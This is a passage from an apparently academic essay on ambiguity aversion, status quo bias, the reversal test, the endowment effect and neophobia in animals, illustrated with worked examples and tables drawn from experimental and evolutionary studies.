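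Kocher and colleagues tested this by having some participants bet on one of two colours and others on one of ten, so the chance of a match was 50% or 10%. Some stood to win €20 and others to lose €20 from money they had received at the start. The experimenters used a list of choices to work out which known chance each person treated as equal to the vague one. About two thirds or more of each group were close to neutral. The last column of the table gives the median of these known chances for the rest, and the other columns show what each rule predicts. A figure below the true chance means ambiguity aversion for people who could win money and ambiguity seeking for people who could lose it.

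| Bet | Fixed penalty of 5 points | Pulled three tenths of the way to 50% | Pulled three tenths of the way to 27% | Median, non-neutral participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning | 45% | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| 10% chance of winning | 5% | 22% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% chance of losing | 55% | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| 10% chance of losing | 15% | 22% | 15% | 15% |

The fixed penalty makes the wrong prediction for a small chance of winning and for an even chance of losing. A default of 50% predicts no effect at even odds, but Ellsberg found one there. A default of about 27% fits all four rows. One can always choose a default and a weight that fit the two winning rows, so the test is whether the same values also fit the two losing rows.

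This is a weak test. Each median comes from 16 to 26 people, whom Kocher and colleagues selected because they were not neutral. With everyone included, the medians were 48% and 12% for the winning bets and 53% and 9% for the losing ones, so the medians for the losing bets deviate in the opposite direction. It is also unclear why the default should be 27%. Enke and Graeber offer no theory of where the default comes from. They mention evidence that people start from equal shares, but with ten colours that would make the default 10%, which is the true chance, so it would not pull estimates away from it.

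Kocher and colleagues tested a fourfold pattern that Trautmann and van de Kuilen had found in their review of earlier experiments. People avoid ambiguity about moderate chances of winning and small chances of losing, and they seek it about small chances of winning and moderate chances of losing. The participants who were not neutral towards ambiguity followed this pattern. This is evidence against any explanation in which ambiguity always lowers an option's value, including the simplest version of the error-correction defence, in which the agent demands the same margin everywhere.

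People may also do both, defaulting to 50:50 and marking down options they are unsure about. When de Clippel and colleagues reanalysed Enke and Graeber's data, they found that moving from complete certainty to complete doubt lowered the value people put on a lottery by about 27%, on top of the pull toward the middle. The default and the markdown together would explain the winning rows of the table. In the losing rows, they would make people avoid an even chance of losing, but the non-neutral participants sought it.

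### How common the aversion is

l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries. They found ambiguity aversion about gains in every country and much weaker aversion about losses.

The aversion is often slight. In Kocher and colleagues' two-colour bet (*Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, 2018), 61% of participants chose the known bag in a single choice, but in the list of choices 63% were close enough to neutral that they may have been indifferent. Someone who is indifferent loses nothing by taking the known bag, so counting choices makes the aversion look stronger than it is. The median participant treated the vague bag as equal to a 48% chance, which someone who isn't risk averse would value about 4% less than an even chance. Aydogan and colleagues measured a much larger gap of 19%, though theirs is an average, which a few strongly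 averse people can raise.

People don't always repeat their choices either. Binmore and colleagues (2012), among others, had questioned whether attitudes to ambiguity stay the same within a single experiment. When Kocher and colleagues repeated the two-colour choice as one item in the list, 73% of participants chose as they had before.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) uses much richer data on 154 people, who repeatedly divided money among three securities at changing prices. Each security paid out in one of three states, one with a known probability of one third and two with unknown probabilities adding up to two thirds. By holding equal amounts of the two uncertain securities, a participant could make her payoff independent of the unknown probabilities.

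Choices made under these conditions were about as consistent with expected utility as choices in an otherwise identical experiment where all the probabilities were known. A model that weighs the worst case against the best gave the better fit for 43% of participants, and a model with a single set of probabilities gave the better fit for 45%. On average, participants were mildly averse to ambiguity. If people avoid ambiguity because they over-apply a habit, a large share of them either never had the habit or don't apply it in the laboratory.

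## Keeping the status quo, and the reversal test

Participants in the urn experiments chose between bets that were all new to them. In most decisions, though, one option is already in place, and people may keep it because they know it better, because switching would take time, effort or money, or simply because it is the current option. Only the last reason counts as status quo bias, so a test for it has to rule out the other two.

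### The questionnaires

Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested whether people favor an option because it is already in place. They gave 486 students written decisions with no money at stake. Each question had a neutral version, in which all the options were new, and several others, each with a different option already in place. In a question about investing an inheritance from a great-uncle, 32% of respondents chose municipal bonds under the neutral wording. When the great-uncle had already put a large part of the money into municipal bonds, 47% chose them, and when he had put it into something else, 21% did.

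Two equations summarise the results:

share choosing an option when it is current = 17% + 0.83 × its share under neutral wording

share choosing it when another option is current = 0.83 × its share under neutral wording

If two options would split respondents evenly when neither is the status quo, making one of them the status quo raises its share to about 59%. With four options that would otherwise get a quarter each, the status quo gets 38.5% and each of the others 20.5%. Roughly these shares would result if 17% of people kept the status quo without thinking and everyone else chose on the merits.

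The least popular options don't fit that pattern. Across the questions with four options, five options each attracted fewer than 10% of respondents under neutral wording. As the current option, they attracted between 11% and 17%, where the equation gives roughly 19% to 25%. The groups were small (24 to 60 people), but being the current option seems to have helped least where an option was plainly worse than the others, as one would expect if people kept what they had unless something else looked clearly better.

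Such a margin would be hard to justify here as a correction for noise, because in most of the questions changing was free and respondents read equally full descriptions of every option. Samuelson and Zeckhauser allow for exceptions in the questions about a safety budget and a prison, where a respondent might infer that somebody had a reason for the existing arrangement.

Their question about water has the same weakness. Respondents played a commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers, and were told how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the earlier figure was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000, so their average rose by about a quarter of the difference between the earlier figures. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treat this as anchoring, or starting from a given number and adjusting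 too little. But the previous commissioner may have known the district, so it is not absurd to give the earlier figure a weight of about a quarter.

In another task the students created their own status quo. Acting as airline managers, they leased aircraft for each of two years and could change their fleet at no cost. Some read a good economic forecast first and a bad one second, and others the reverse. In the clearest version, 87% of those who read the good forecast first responded to it by leasing a large fleet, compared with 66% of those who read it second. The comparison is imperfect because the students had more fleets to choose from in the second year. Two of the four versions showed no reliable effect.

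### Health plans and pensions

Outside the laboratory, people often keep the same option for years, but that alone doesn't show bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser take an example from the economist Richard Schmalensee, in which a consumer chooses between two brands that look identical, each with a 90% chance of being reliable. Nine buyers in ten will find the brand they happened to try first reliable and stay with it. They are right to stay, because the other brand can at best be equally good.

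Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore compared people who already had an option with newcomers. In 1980, 62% of enrolled Harvard employees had the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield health plan. The university then added several rival plans, and by 1986 the share had fallen to about 30%. Most of the shift came from new staff, and only about 3% of employees changed plans in a typical year.

| Age | Blue Cross share, first enrolled 1985–86 | Blue Cross share, enrolled before 1980 |
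|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

To bring the established employees' choices close to those of the newcomers, about ten times as many would have had to switch each year.

Some of this may be a switching cost. An employee who joins a plan that restricts which doctors she can see may have to give up one she trusts, while a newcomer to the area may have no doctor to lose. The one large movement between plans came when Blue Cross introduced a version with lower premiums and higher deductibles, and 466 people, about 5% of all enrollees, moved to it from the standard plan in a single year. They could keep their doctors, and they could easily judge the new plan because it differed from the old one in only a few respects. We can't separate these two explanations with the data, but neither is mere attachment to what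 one has.

The pension data show more inertia but are weaker evidence of bias. American academics divided their retirement contributions between TIAA, a fund of bonds and other loans, and CREF, a stock fund, and could change the division every year at no cost. Only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so. But new and established participants of the same age chose similar divisions, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser had no change in preferences that they could use to measure bias.

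The survey undermines the defence that people have usually tried several options and kept the best. Only one participant in three called the original division an informed choice, one in four called it a guess, and almost half had split the money equally. Keeping a guess for twelve years does not mean that the participant has compared it with other divisions.

### The reversal test

It is harder to detect bias when there are no newcomers to compare with, as with proposals to change a whole society. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a method for such cases. They use "status quo bias" only for an inappropriate preference for the present state, and they argue as follows:

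1. Suppose a proposal would change something that comes in degrees, such as how long people live.
2. Usually only a few levels are local optima, meaning levels from which a small change either way makes things worse.
3. Someone who thinks that both more and less would be worse is claiming that the present level is one of those few.
4. Without a special reason, it would be a coincidence if it were.
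5. So she owes an explanation of why the present level can't be improved. If she has none, there is reason to suspect bias.

Bostrom and Ord's main case is a medically safe and affordable treatment that raises human intelligence. Critics fear that cleverer people would be more easily bored, more competitive or better at inventing weapons, or that the treatment would deepen inequality. Bostrom and Ord ask those critics whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence slightly. Nearly all would say no, and must then explain why the current level of intelligence happens to be about right.

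One possible explanation is that evolution has already found the best level. Bostrom and Ord accept this for the ratio of heart size to body size but not for intelligence. Reading and abstract reasoning matter more now than they did on the savanna. Larger brains need more food and make births more dangerous, but food is now easier to get and births are safer. Evolution may also have missed improvements that required several mutations at once, and it favours reproduction rather than a good life.

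Another explanation is that changing is expensive or disruptive, even if the new level would be better. The United States may be right to keep its old units of measurement for this reason. In the case of intelligence, schools might have to rewrite their curricula, but only once, and the benefit would last. The critic may also appeal to risk, if the possible losses are large and the possible gains small. Bostrom and Ord reply that the gains are uncertain as well as the losses. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* that debates whether to become as intelligent as modern humans but cannot foresee music or medicine. Uncertainty supports the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

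### A well-adjusted default

Noise gives the defender of the status quo a further answer, though one that requires some evidence about how the present level came about. Suppose the commuter has adjusted her departure time over the years and now leaves at 7:40. She loses points equal to the square of the distance between her departure and the best one, measured in steps of ten minutes. She doesn't know the best time, but it is as likely to be earlier as later, and it follows a normal distribution around 7:40 with a standard deviation of one step. If the best time is θ steps after 7:40, leaving one step later changes her result by

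θ² − (θ − 1)² = 2θ − 1

Since θ averages zero, leaving at either 7:30 or 7:50 is on average 1 point worse for her than leaving at 7:40. Yet there is a 62% chance that one of the two would be better, because the best time is probably more than five minutes from 7:40, but she doesn't know whether it is earlier or later.

So the third premise is too strong. The commuter can turn down a change in either direction while thinking her present time is probably not the best. She believes only that each change, taken alone, is worse on average. She still passes the reversal test, because she can explain this belief by pointing to years of adjustment.

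She also has reason to apply a caution margin in both directions. The true gain from leaving a step later has an average of −1 and a variance of 4. If a friend's remark gives her an estimate of that gain with a noise variance of 16, she should leave later only if the estimate exceeds 4 points. The numbers are the same as for the commuter whose known bus was worth 1.

This defence depends on how well the current option has been adjusted. If the best time is typically three steps from 7:40, the best margin falls to about 0.4. Suppose her office then moves further away, so that the best time is, on average, a step earlier than 7:40. Leaving at 7:30 would gain her a point on average, and if she still refuses to change in either direction, she is biased. Bostrom and Ord's objections to the evolutionary answer work in the same way. Each is a reason to think that evolution's adjustments are now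 off, often in a known direction.

Noisy estimates alone don't answer the reversal test. If neither direction of change is worse on average, only a risk-averse person has reason to require that a change look better by some margin. Bostrom and Ord reply that higher intelligence would also help people avert dangers such as pandemics, so a person who dislikes risk must count the risks of not changing too.

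Confidence about one direction is also evidence about the other. If the commuter learned that leaving a step earlier would cost her 5 points, she could work out that the best time is two steps later, so that leaving one step later would gain her 3. If it would cost her only 1.5, leaving later would cost her 0.5. The reversal test therefore has most force against people who are sure that a small reduction would do serious harm, as most people are about intelligence. (The inference assumes a smooth curve. It fails if any change at all carries a large fixed cost.)

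The average loss from changing a well-adjusted default grows with the square of the size of the change, so the commuter loses a hundredth of a point by leaving a minute later. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less decisive about very large changes, because an optimum is more likely to lie somewhere in a wide interval than in a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise.

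Bostrom and Ord quote a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics that comes close to applying the test to the length of life. The council worried about much longer lives, said it would not favour shorter ones, and denied that the present average was ideal. As the departure time example shows, these statements don't contradict each other. But the council would need some reason to think the present average is well adjusted. American life expectancy had risen by thirty years in a century and had never settled at one level.

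### The double reversal test

Transition costs and risks are hard to weigh, and bias can affect the judgment, so Bostrom and Ord add a second test. In their hypothetical case, a chemical that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate, and most people would take it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and as the damage heals, people will become more intelligent than they ever were. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then poison the water to prevent this.

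Almost everyone finds the idea absurd. But if they do nothing, they end up as if they had taken the therapy with no poison in the water. Bostrom and Ord argue that anyone who welcomes that result should have welcomed the therapy in the first place. A person can't defend both steps by appeal to "the status quo", because the first preserves the present level and the second preserves the practice of not interfering.

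A well-adjusted default passes this test. Bostrom and Ord give the example of height. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. If something threatened to make people shorter, society might have reason to give growth hormone, and it would have reason to stop once the threat had passed. Likewise, if a new puppy woke the commuter early, she would find a way to keep leaving at 7:40, and she would stop doing so once the puppy no longer woke her. People who defend a level because it works well will correct a drift in both steps, so someone who would correct only the first was not really defending the level.

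The poison case isn't a perfect mirror, however, because people may recoil from poisoning a water supply for reasons unrelated to how intelligent people ought to be. Bostrom and Ord ask readers to consider only consequences, and acknowledge that the difference between acting and allowing may matter to people who care about other things. Probably few readers can set that difference aside when they consult their intuitions.

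### Prizing what exists

Some philosophers defend a preference for existing things on grounds that don't depend on how well anyone can judge the alternatives. G. A. Cohen argued that it would be wrong to destroy a valuable thing just to replace it with something slightly more valuable. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses a view of this kind to argue that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. He defines the bias as a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, which leaves open whether the bias is irrational. He thinks there may be a reason to prefer an existing thing that would not exist if the thing were not already there, although its being the status quo is not itself that reason.

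This conservatism about value differs from conservatism about evidence, which favours existing things because people know more about them. Suppose a town knows for certain that a new station would be a slightly more valuable building than its old one. On the evidence alone it should rebuild, but Cohen would keep the old station. Now suppose the site is empty and the town must choose between a familiar design and one nobody has built. Caution about noisy estimates favours the familiar design, but Cohen's principle doesn't apply, since neither building exists.

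Nebel gives an example of conservatism about evidence. He has only ever owned Apple computers, is more than satisfied with them and doesn't know what another make would be like, so he prefers the safe option. He counts this among the considerations that often justify keeping the status quo, along with transition costs and the effort of deliberating. He notes, however, that economists find status quo bias even when people seem equally well informed about every option. Someone with full information would have no reason to be cautious about noise, but would still have a reason to cherish what exists.

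Philosophers disagree about what that reason is. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three accounts and prefers one he calls object-affecting. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) traces the reason to certain properties of the thing itself and claims to bypass status quo bias altogether. On any of these views, the great-uncle's municipal bonds are poor candidates for protection, because an heir values them for the money they will bring, and another investment can bring money too.

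### Bewley's inertia

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed that a person may instead keep the status quo because she is unable to rank her options. Like the maxmin agent, Bewley's agent considers a set of probability assignments. She prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every assignment. If it is better under some and worse under others, she has no preference, and Bewley assumes inertia, meaning that she keeps what she has.

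Sir Percy's bet on heads is an example. Its average result could be anything from a loss of 6 cents to a gain of 16 cents, depending on the coin. If Bewley's agent doesn't hold the bet, she won't accept it, because it might lose on average. If she already holds it, she won't give it up for nothing, because it might gain. Sir Percy, who judges by the worst case, would give it up for nothing, because he dislikes ambiguity even in a bet he already holds.

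The inertia protects her from one kind of loss. Suppose she can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, and adding $100 to the Paris salary doesn't change that. If she swapped freely between jobs she couldn't rank, she might exchange the Paris job with the extra $100 for the Rome job, and then the Rome job for the Paris job without it. If she instead keeps her current job whenever she can't rank it against the alternative, she won't make the first exchange.

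The usual objection to this inertia is that if she can't rank two options, nothing she believes or wants favours the current one, and a coin toss would be just as consistent with her values. Like Sir Percy, she may also miss a sure gain if she considers his two opposite bets one at a time. And if she takes a very wide range of probabilities seriously, she will hardly ever change anything.

Her inertia also differs from a caution margin because it depends on which option she already has, not on what she knows about the options. Suppose the commuter knows that the bus is worth 1 and estimates from a leaflet that the tram is worth 3, but finds any value from −1 to 7 plausible for the tram. If she already takes the bus, she stays with it because the tram might be worse. If her employer has just given her a tram pass, she stays with the tram because it might be better. A commuter with a caution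 margin of 4 takes the bus in both cases. In the questionnaires, the experimenters decided which option was current, and respondents knew the same amount about every option, so the results look more like inertia than like the correction of errors.

### Reference points as information

People often demand much more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Thaler named this the endowment effect in 1980. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students were given, at random, either a decorated mug or a bar of Swiss chocolate. When offered a swap, about 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord don't count this as a clear case of bias, since the students may have grown fond of their gifts. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the same pattern with offices. Firms in an old building would pay a premium of about 10% of the new rent to move to a newer building. Firms in the newer building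 wanted a rent cut of about 22% to move to the old one, even though the landlord paid for the move in both cases.

Economists usually attribute the endowment effect to loss aversion. In this explanation, the owner of a mug feels its loss more strongly than a buyer feels the gain (*Inertia and loss aversion*, 2006). Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Reference Points as Information*. They assume people are unsure how much they value things but can often tell which of two things is better. Someone may not know what earning $90 today is worth to her, but she knows it is worth less than the $100 she usually earns.

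She therefore learns a good deal from a comparison with something familiar. Suppose the commuter knows that the comfort of her bus is worth exactly 1 to her, and her beliefs about the tram's comfort are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If she learns from one ride only that the tram is more comfortable, she rules out everything below 1 and her average estimate rises to 2.6. If she learns that it is less comfortable, her estimate falls to −0.6. A tiny difference in the tram's true comfort, from just below 1 to just above it, can thus change her estimate by more than 3 points. She will seem to react strongly to gains and losses relative to the bus even though she has no special feelings about losing.

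This also explains why people like changes that are improvements in every respect. Suppose one new job pays more than the current job for shorter hours, and another pays more still for longer hours. Comparing the first job with the familiar one raises the person's estimate of how good both its pay and its hours are. Comparing the second raises her estimate for pay but lowers it for hours. Dean and colleagues also derive which reference point is most informative. If she knows all the candidates equally well, the most informative is the outcome she expects on average. If she knows the status quo much better, it is the status quo, provided that isn't too far from what usually happens.

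None of this yet produces an endowment effect. To get one, Dean and colleagues assume that people are cautious about their own valuations, and so penalize an option by half their degree of caution times the variance that remains in their estimate. The risk-averse commuter's penalty on the tram has the same form. Dean and colleagues also assume that people have better information about the situation they are in, perhaps because they pay more attention to it.

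Suppose a mug is worth $10 on average to everyone, and a person's caution is 0.5. The variance is 2 for her current situation and 8 for the other, so the penalties are $0.50 and $2. An owner values having the mug at $9.50 and not having it at −$2, so she wants $11.50 for it. A buyer values having it at $8 and not having it at −$0.50, so she will pay $8.50. (The full formula also has a term for what each learns from the comparison.) If people had no uncertainty about value, the two prices would be equal. Dean and colleagues point to evidence that experience with a good, or knowledge of its market price, changes the size of the gap.

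The assumption about information is easier to accept for offices than for mugs. A student who received a mug ten minutes ago has lived without it all her life, so it is odd to suppose that she can judge the value of having it more accurately than the value of not having it. Thaler's wine lover also fits the assumption poorly, since he knows the auction price and has been drinking the wine.

Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of California electricity customers that shows how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. Two groups, one with much more reliable service than the other, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Most customers chose the combination they already had (60.2% of the group with more reliable service and 58.3% of the other), and few chose the other group's (5.7% and 5.8%). Each group had lived with its own service, so better information could explain the result,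 but so could Bewley's inertia or loss aversion. Separating these explanations would require people who know one option well but currently have another, like the commuter with a new tram pass.

Even where the information account is right, it doesn't show that the endowment effect corrects errors. The people in the model are Bayesians who have already shrunk their estimates by the right amount. Their caution is an additional dislike of uncertainty, and they would do better on average without it.

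## Fear of novelty in animals and the evolutionary argument

People who prefer to keep the mug or pension plan they already have may be following a very old habit. Animals from insects to apes avoid objects, foods and places because they are new, which biologists call neophobia. If so many species evolved this habit, caution about unfamiliar things presumably helped them survive and reproduce. But it could have helped in several ways, and correcting noisy estimates is only one of them.

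### What neophobia is

Neophobia differs from a lack of curiosity and from general fearfulness. A bird may ignore a new object because objects don't interest it, or stay in a corner because its whole cage frightens it. To isolate neophobia, researchers usually put a strange object beside an animal's ordinary food, time how long the animal takes to touch the food, and subtract the time it takes when the object is absent. The food gives even an incurious bird a reason to approach, and the subtraction corrects for how hungry or active the bird is.

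Greggor, Thornton and Clayton note in *Neophobia is not only avoidance* that psychologists and behavioural ecologists use these tests to measure things as different as anxiety and wariness of predators. The two fields have reached conflicting results using varied protocols, so it is unclear what the tests measure. Greggor and colleagues want tests that consider both how an animal assesses a new thing and what that thing would mean in its natural surroundings. In house sparrows, avoidance of new objects doesn't predict avoidance of new places, according to *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

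Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, doubt that anything is wholly new to an animal. They argue that its brain compares each new thing with past experiences and inborn fears, and that the animal avoids whatever is similar enough to something bad. On this account, an inborn fear works rather like a prior supplied by evolution. Experience then narrows the fear as the animal learns which frightening things are harmless.

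### Rare but costly mistakes

Suppose an animal finds a food it has never eaten. With probability 0.9 the food is wholesome and eating it gains 1 point, and with probability 0.1 it is poisonous and eating it loses 20. Walking away scores 0.

average value of eating = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

The animal should refuse, although the food is probably safe. In ten refusals it gives up nine good meals, worth 9 points, and avoids one poisoning, which would lose it 20. An observer who knew which foods were safe would think it timid in nine of the ten cases. With these stakes it should eat only if the chance of poison is below 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

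This motive for caution is different from correcting a noisy estimate. The animal in the example knows the odds exactly, so it has no error to correct, and an ideal reasoner would also refuse. The animal doesn't need to dislike risk or ambiguity to refuse, because refusing gives a better outcome on average.

Noise matters once the animal has some evidence about the particular food. Suppose the food's smell is right 80% of the time, for wholesome and poisonous food alike. If the food smells fine, the chance of poison falls from 10% to 2.7%, eating is worth 0.43 on average, and the animal should eat. If the smell is right only 60% of the time, food that smells fine still has a 6.9% chance of being poisonous. Eating it is worth −0.45 on average, so the animal should refuse all new food, even food that smells fine. The animal should eat food that smells fine only if the smell is right more than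 about 69% of the time.

If the penalty for eating poison is only 1 point, the animal should eat everything at either level of accuracy, even food that smells bad. As with the commuter's margin, poor information favours refusal only if refusing is already better on average, which was true in the earlier case because the penalty was high.

People seem to differ both in how well they tell foods apart and in how cautious they are when unsure. In *Better safe than sorry*, Foinant, Gagliardi and colleagues (2026) studied food neophobia in adults using signal detection theory, which measures the two separately. They conclude that efforts to get people to accept healthier or more sustainable new foods should address both poor discrimination and a bias toward caution. Someone who can't tell foods apart well has more reason to lean toward refusal, as the animal with the unreliable nose does, so the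 two may be hard to treat separately.

### Danger and ignorance in the wild

If neophobia arises because some mistakes do more harm than others, it should be stronger where mistakes are more dangerous. Rats are a good test case because they can't vomit and so can't easily undo a bad meal. A few studies have found domesticated rats and birds less neophobic than wild ones. This fits the prediction, since a wrong guess about something new rarely does harm in captivity. Dorfman and colleagues point out that the wild and domesticated animals had grown up in the same captive conditions, which suggests an inborn difference. But one study of rats in the wild found no neophobia at all. Dorfman and colleagues suggest that the bait may have been too tempting. In the example, an animal that would lose 2 points by going hungry should eat the new food, which loses it 1.1 points on average.

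The evidence from fish is more direct. Brown, Ferrari and colleagues (2013) reported that fish and amphibians exposed to high background predation risk became wary of unfamiliar smells. *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* (Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of effect in another species. A fish from a safe tank knows as little about a new smell as one from a dangerous tank, so the difference is unlikely to come from noise in their judgments. The fish from the dangerous tank has learned that bad things are common. Its wariness also appears to be useful, since in an experiment that Dorfman and colleagues describe, fish that had met predator cues early in captivity survived better in the wild.

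An experiment on wild guppies comes closer to varying how much animals know while keeping danger high. In *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*, Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023) presented novel predator models and feeding patches to two populations that both faced many predators. Stream conditions varied, and they expected some of these conditions to make information harder to get. The fish's neophobia was related to water speed, the complexity of the surroundings and pool width. This fits the idea that animals are more cautious when they can judge less, although fast water may also make it harder to escape.

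Comparisons between species cover far more animals but separate the motives less well. In the largest, *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (2025), Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues measured how long novel objects delayed 1,439 birds of 136 species. They used the same colours for every object and made each one a third to half the size of the bird. Species with broader diets were less neophobic, delaying about 62 seconds less for each additional type of food in their diet, counted from one to seven. Migratory species delayed about 136 seconds longer than resident ones, though the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 seconds to over four and a half minutes.

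Miller and colleagues predicted both results. Migrants have little time to get to know the places they pass through, which may also be more dangerous, so their caution could reflect noisy judgment, the harm a mistake could do, or both. The finding about diet is harder to interpret. Specialists may have little to gain from new food, but Miller and colleagues emphasise another possibility, that neophobic species stayed specialists because they wouldn't try other foods. About 90% of the birds lived in zoos or laboratories, which may have changed their behaviour.

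### Monkeys, apes and unknown odds

Avoiding a strange object differs from avoiding unknown odds, so an experimenter testing animals for ambiguity aversion has to teach them what known odds look like and then hide the odds.

Hayden, Heilbronner and Platt tested four rhesus macaques for ambiguity aversion in 2010. The monkeys chose between two gambles for juice. The odds were normally visible, but on some trials the experimenters covered part of one gamble. The monkeys preferred the gamble with visible odds even when choosing it earned them less juice. They avoided the other gamble more as more of it was hidden, and the aversion faded as they learned how much juice the covered gambles tended to yield.

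Risk aversion can't easily explain this. In the laboratory, macaques strongly prefer risky rewards to safe ones of similar average value, as Heilbronner and Hayden (2013) discuss in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*. They attribute the taste for risk partly to the tasks, in which the stakes are tiny and the gambles come one after another. (When macaques move about freely to find food, they are risk averse, according to *Macaques are risk-averse in a freely moving foraging task*.)

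Apes show a similar pattern. In *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, chimpanzees chose a risky reward over a safe one 65% of the time and bonobos 39%. Yet Rosati and Hare found in 2011 that both species preferred an option whose odds they knew to one whose odds they didn't.

These results count against explanations that depend on human social life. Monkeys have nobody to blame them for a poor guess, and they probably don't suspect the experimenter of rigging the rewards. Their aversion could still come from error correction or from a plain dislike of unknown odds. Both explanations predict that the aversion will fade with experience, because experience reduces both the noise and the ambiguity.

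*Children do not exhibit ambiguity aversion despite intact familiarity bias* (Li, Brannon and Huettel, 2015) found ambiguity aversion in adults but not in children aged 8 and 9, who still preferred what was familiar. This doesn't rule out that people inherited ambiguity aversion from an ancestor they share with macaques, because an inherited trait can appear late, as puberty does. But the children favoured the familiar without minding unknown odds, so an evolutionary explanation of familiarity bias doesn't automatically cover ambiguity aversion, or the reverse.

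### Risks that a whole lineage shares

Selection could also favour avoiding untested options because relatives who try the same thing share the same risk. Suppose each animal that eats its usual plant leaves one surviving offspring, so its lineage stays the same size. A new plant gives 1.5 offspring in a good year and 0.6 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The new plant's average is higher, at 1.05, but if the whole lineage eats it, one good year and one bad year together multiply the lineage's size by 0.9, so over many years the lineage tends to shrink.

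If good and bad luck strike each animal separately, about half the lineage does well in any generation, and the lineage grows by 5%. If the whole lineage has a good or bad year together, its size after many generations is the product of the yearly figures. One good and one bad year multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The growth that matters in the long run is then the geometric mean:

geometric mean = (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n)

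where w₁ to wₙ are the growth factors of the n generations. For the new plant it is √0.9, or about 0.95. The next table gives the result after 100 generations, half of them good.

| What the lineage does | Good year | Bad year | Size after 100 generations, from a start of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eat the usual plant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All eat the new plant, each with its own luck | 1.05 | 1.05 | about 130 |
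| All eat the new plant, with shared luck | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.005 |
| A quarter eat the new plant, with shared luck | 1.125 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

When luck is shared, the average size of a lineage that eats the new plant is still about 130, because a few very lucky lineages become enormous, but about 86% end up smaller than they began. If a shared mistake ever kills everyone, the lineage ends, however good its other years were. The economist Arthur Robson worked out in 1996 that selection should therefore make animals more averse to risks that a whole population shares than to equally large risks that strike individuals separately.

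Untested options tend to carry risks that relatives share. If one berry in fifty from a familiar bush is rotten, each animal that eats one takes its own small chance. But if a new kind of berry is poisonous, it is poisonous to every relative that eats it.

By the same reasoning, selection would favour Ellsberg's known urn, a preference that error correction couldn't explain. Suppose a winning draw is worth 1.5 offspring and a losing one 0.6. A lineage that bets on red from the 50:50 urn grows by 5% a generation. If the other urn holds either 30 or 70 red balls out of 100 in each generation, with equal chances, a lineage that bets on red from it grows by a factor of 0.87 or 1.23, or 3.4% a generation in the long run. This difference depends on the relatives all betting on red. If each tossed a coin to pick its colour, their luck would again be independent and the lineage would grow by 5% from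 either urn.

Under the best policy in the table, a quarter of the lineage should likewise eat the new plant, which predicts that some animals will be bolder than others. Individual differences do seem to be stable, at least over a few weeks. When Miller and colleagues retested birds of the 136 species beside novel objects, consistent differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in their delays. This is only weak support, because many other processes could produce such differences.

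### From evolved to rational

An animal that eats the new plant leaves 1.05 offspring on average, whether or not its relatives have the same luck. If it cared only about that average, it should eat the plant. Avoiding the plant protects the lineage, but a person choosing lunch has no obvious reason to share that goal.

When a habit outlasts the conditions that made it useful, the loss can be about as large as the original gain. In a supermarket, the chance of serious harm from a new food might be 1 in 10,000, so eating it would be worth almost the full point. Someone who still refuses loses nearly as much each time as the 1.1 points her ancestors gained by refusing.

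How serious this mismatch is depends on how far animals adjust. Dorfman and colleagues report that animals in cities and at the edges of a spreading invasion are generally less neophobic than others of their species. They add that most such comparisons can't show whether selection or experience caused the difference, and they propose raising both groups in a laboratory to find out. The wary fish clearly became cautious within their own lifetimes. But an animal can become less wary only by meeting new things that turn out harmless, so one that avoids everything new will never learn that its surroundings have become safe.

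A further weakness is that evolutionary explanations are easy to fit after the event. Miller and colleagues expected birds in groups to be less neophobic, since a group shares the danger. Birds in groups turned out to be more so in several of the analyses, and the suggested explanation is that each waits for another to go first. For body size, one hypothesis predicted that larger birds would be bolder and another that they would be more timid, so either result would have counted as support for something. (There was no effect.)

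The results for crows and their relatives do not fit the evolutionary argument neatly either. Miller, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Socio-ecological correlates of neophobia in corvids*, tested 241 birds of ten species. Species that live in large flocks were less afraid of new objects than those in small flocks, as predicted, but more afraid of new food. Species that use cities were also less afraid of new objects. But across the 136 species of the later study, use of human-altered habitats made no clear difference.

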